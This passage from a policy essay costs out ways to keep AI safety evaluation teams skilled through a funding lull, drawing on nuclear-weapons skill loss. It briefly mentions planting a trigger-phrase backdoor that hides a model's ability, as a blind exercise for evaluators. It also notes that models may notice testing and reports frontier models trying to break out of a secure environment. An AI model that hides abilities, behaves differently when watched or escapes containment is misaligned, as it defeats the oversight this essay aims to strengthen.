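*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that outside groups have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. It puts UK AISI at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That is at most £660,000 a year per technical employee, including computing, management and all other costs. The table uses this rate, so its figures are probably too high.

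| Measure | What the money would buy each year | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small, steady workload | Four assessments, each taking six people three weeks | £0.9 million |
| Old models and test environments | One engineer and some computing | £0.7 million |
| Apprenticeship | Nine trainees, three of whom finish | £5.9 million |
| Paid reserve | Two weeks' work from each of 20 former staff | £0.5 million |
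| Blind exercises | Two people for three months to build them | £0.3 million |
| Second team | The same four assessments again | £0.9 million |

Without the apprenticeships, the total is about £3.3 million a year, an eighth of the cost of a working team of 40 at the same rate.

#### A small, steady workload

A team that did four assessments a year would practice the whole job each time, from getting access to a model to explaining the results to its developer. The Defense Science Board thought that only real work reliably kept unusual weapons skills alive, and evaluation is cheap enough to continue at a low level during a lull.

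Legal requirements may soon provide some of this work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that, starting in 2028, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. California's new law is less useful because it sets standards for evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one.

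Kalkar and colleagues also want companies to pay compulsory fees into a separate fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They propose this to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, but it would also protect the evaluators' work if donors lost interest.

Evaluation could turn into running checklists. A team that ran the same checklist for six years would get plenty of practice at operating software but very little at thinking of new tests. At least one of the four yearly assessments should therefore require the team to design a test itself.

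#### Old models that still run

Y-12's pilot plant gave staff a place to make mistakes with few consequences while the new FOGBANK plant was under construction. Evaluators could practice in a similar way on an old model that still runs, using the tools, simulated computers and questions that earlier testers used on it. A newcomer could repeat an old test and, if the score differed, try to find out why.

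Companies make this difficult by withdrawing their old models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these, 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which people can reach only through the maker's service. By June 2026, a third of those papers relied on at least one model that its maker had shut down. Only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so a later team often could not tell which version to request.

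Ten of the fifteen models measured in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) were no longer available about ten weeks later. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports a median of 538 days between a biomedical paper's publication and the retirement of the model it used. At either rate, few of today's closed models would outlast a six-year lull unless somebody made a special effort to keep them.

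Testers can preserve open-weight models themselves by downloading them, since a downloaded version never changes, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out. For closed models, they would need the developer to promise to keep each old version and let evaluators run it, ideally including a copy without safeguards. The estimate in the table excludes the developer's cost of doing this. If the developer refuses, testers can still save the raw outputs and date every measurement, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends.

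Practicing on old models that are too weak to notice they are being tested cannot prepare evaluators for a model that does notice. And stored models are useless if nobody has the time or money to use them, as NNSA found with its pilot plant.

#### Apprenticeship

Working beside an experienced evaluator is probably the best way to learn the judgements that written procedures leave out, such as when to distrust a low score. It is also by far the most expensive of the six measures, even without the experts' own time, which the table leaves out. Managers short of money would be tempted to cut it first, as the weapons complex cut hiring in the 1990s.

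Apprenticeship could decline even without a lull. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that practitioners fear a "seed-corn problem", in which AI tools take over junior engineers' work and companies have nobody to replace the senior ones. If AI agents read the transcripts and repair the faulty tools, a new evaluator could learn much less in three busy years than the people who did this work by hand.

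#### A paid reserve of people who have left

The Chiles Commission's idea of paying former staff to come back for a week or two each year suits evaluators better than it suited machinists. Unlike a retired plutonium worker, a former evaluator can practise a good deal at home with a computer and access to a model. Former evaluators who have joined an AI company may also be working with newer systems than the old team has seen.

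Those people also have the most obvious conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule barring people from evaluating a company if they or their close relatives hold shares in it. That would exclude many former evaluators from the work they know best, but they could still train newcomers on open-weight models or help build exercises.

#### Blind exercises with known answers

Evaluators can plant faults as a modest substitute for the nuclear tests that used to reveal weapons designers' mistakes. An organiser could train a small model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, or alter the software so that it discards the model's reasoning after each step. The organiser would then give the model to a team without mentioning the fault and see whether the team found it.

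Kalkar and colleagues recommend a method that forensic laboratories use. Where possible, the organisers slip test cases into routine work, so that the examiners do not know which cases are real. The results then show how examiners perform on an ordinary day rather than when they know they are being tested.

Repeating such exercises every year would also show whether a team was getting worse. But an organiser can plant only faults that somebody has already thought of. Before the real failure, nobody could have set Y-12's chemists an exercise on the impurity missing from FOGBANK.

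#### More than one team

A second team can catch the first one's mistakes, and it can continue the work if the first loses its funding or its access to models. This works best if the two teams think differently. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and AI company staff share social circles and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Los Alamos and Livermore have a similar problem because both rely on simulation.

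Shared software creates a further risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. This helps evaluators who move between these groups start work quickly, but a fault in Inspect could cause the same errors in all their results. The second team should at least write its own tests and occasionally run them on different software.

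In a severe lull, splitting the staff could do more harm than good. If a team of twelve has only one biologist, dividing it into two teams of six leaves one team without a biologist.

#### Where to start

If transformative AI arrives within five years, a reserve or a store of old models may prove unnecessary, and the experts who set it up could have spent the time on current models. Dated records, blind exercises and second opinions improve evaluations immediately, so they are worth having even if no lull comes. The strongest reason to start saving old models soon is that nobody can save them once the developer deletes them.

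### An illustrative team of 40

A hypothetical team of 40 trained evaluators loses 15 per cent of its members each year and replaces none of them. After six years, about 15 are left (40 × 0.85⁶).

When funding returns, each expert takes on one newcomer, who needs three years of training. Trained staff still leave at 15 per cent a year, but every newcomer finishes the training. After three years, 61 per cent of the original experts remain (0.85³), and the newly trained staff equal the original experts in number. Each three-year round therefore multiplies the number of experts by 1.61.

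If three people instead finish training in each year of the lull, each year's total is 85 per cent of the previous year's, plus three.

| Years since the lull began | Nobody trained during the lull | Three finish training each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 20.9 | 30.4 |
| 6 (lull ends) | 15.1 | 27.5 |
| 9 | 24.4 | 44.5 |
| 12 | 39.3 | Already recovered |

The first team needs about six years to recover and the second needs no more than three. But the second has about nine trainees at any time, so by the end of the lull it employs about 21 more people than the first, at a cost of up to £14 million a year. Whether this is worth paying depends on what AI companies would release in the three extra years the first team spends recovering.

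The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Each of the last two rows below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Recovery if nobody trained | Recovery if three finished each year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' training, and every newcomer finishes | About 6 years | 3 years |
| Newcomers also leave at 15 per cent a year | 15 years | 6 years |
| Training takes only one year | 2 years | 1 year |

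If newcomers leave as often as experts do, each round multiplies the team by only 1.23, and recovery takes longer than the lull. But if a newcomer can learn the job in a year, the team recovers within two years even after a complete hiring freeze, so the case for paying trainees throughout the lull is weak. Nobody has measured how long it takes to train an evaluator, and a funder should find out before paying for a large programme.

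The calculation also overstates how much skill remains on the team that trains nobody, because it is based on headcount and leaves out practice. The 15 who stayed might have spent six years on other work, and perhaps none of them knows how to test for biological risks.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Y-12 had to match an old material because a warhead's design stays fixed for decades. AI systems keep changing, so evaluators rarely need an exact copy of an old test, except to compare a new model with an earlier one. The danger is that they will perfectly preserve a test that no longer measures anything useful.

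A lull is most dangerous when it affects only evaluators' funding while AI keeps improving. Evaluators can partly prepare for this. METR's progress report mentions research on simulating work with models that can carry out 200-hour tasks, which lets staff think through problems before they have such models.

Evaluators also have more places to practise than pit makers do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put employment in Britain's AI assurance industry at 12,500, whereas a pit maker who leaves the weapons complex has no other employer in the country. This comparison somewhat overstates evaluators' opportunities, because somebody who checks recruitment software for bias learns a lot about measurement but gets no practice at drawing out a model's ability to help with a biological attack. Cyber evaluators have the most chances to practise, since ordinary companies regularly pay people to break into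 their computer systems.

Most AI evaluation needs no dedicated facility, but that is becoming less true. After its August incident, UK AISI had to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they ran and redesign some of them, which occupied several of its teams. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment built for training and evaluation, which the company's strongest models then tried to break out of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that outside auditors need secure infrastructure too. These facilities and controls could decay in a lull. Engineers could rebuild them much faster than they could rebuild a plutonium facility, but until they did, a team might be unable to test the most dangerous abilities.

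Evaluators may be worse off than warhead makers only in having less time to relearn lost skills. NNSA could spend years relearning how to make pits because the old ones were still good. Evaluators can't rely on old safety results in the same way, because those results don't cover new models. AI companies would probably keep many of their engineers through a lull, since they would still have products to sell, and could release stronger models within months of its end. Six years would be far too long to wait for a full team of evaluators. Having a few evaluators who can start good work immediately therefore matters more than how many a country has when the lull ends.

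Keeping people practising, rather than relying on archives, is at least as important for evaluation as for warheads, because evaluation archives go out of date sooner. The warning from the pilot plant, that managers will take money from preparations when neglecting them does no immediate harm, applies at least as strongly. Exact records matter less than they did for FOGBANK, although notes on failed tests would still save a later team some time. NNSA's advice after the W87 to demonstrate each process "early and often" applies almost unchanged. After a lull, a team should rerun an old evaluation with a known answer before anyone relies on its judgement of a new model.
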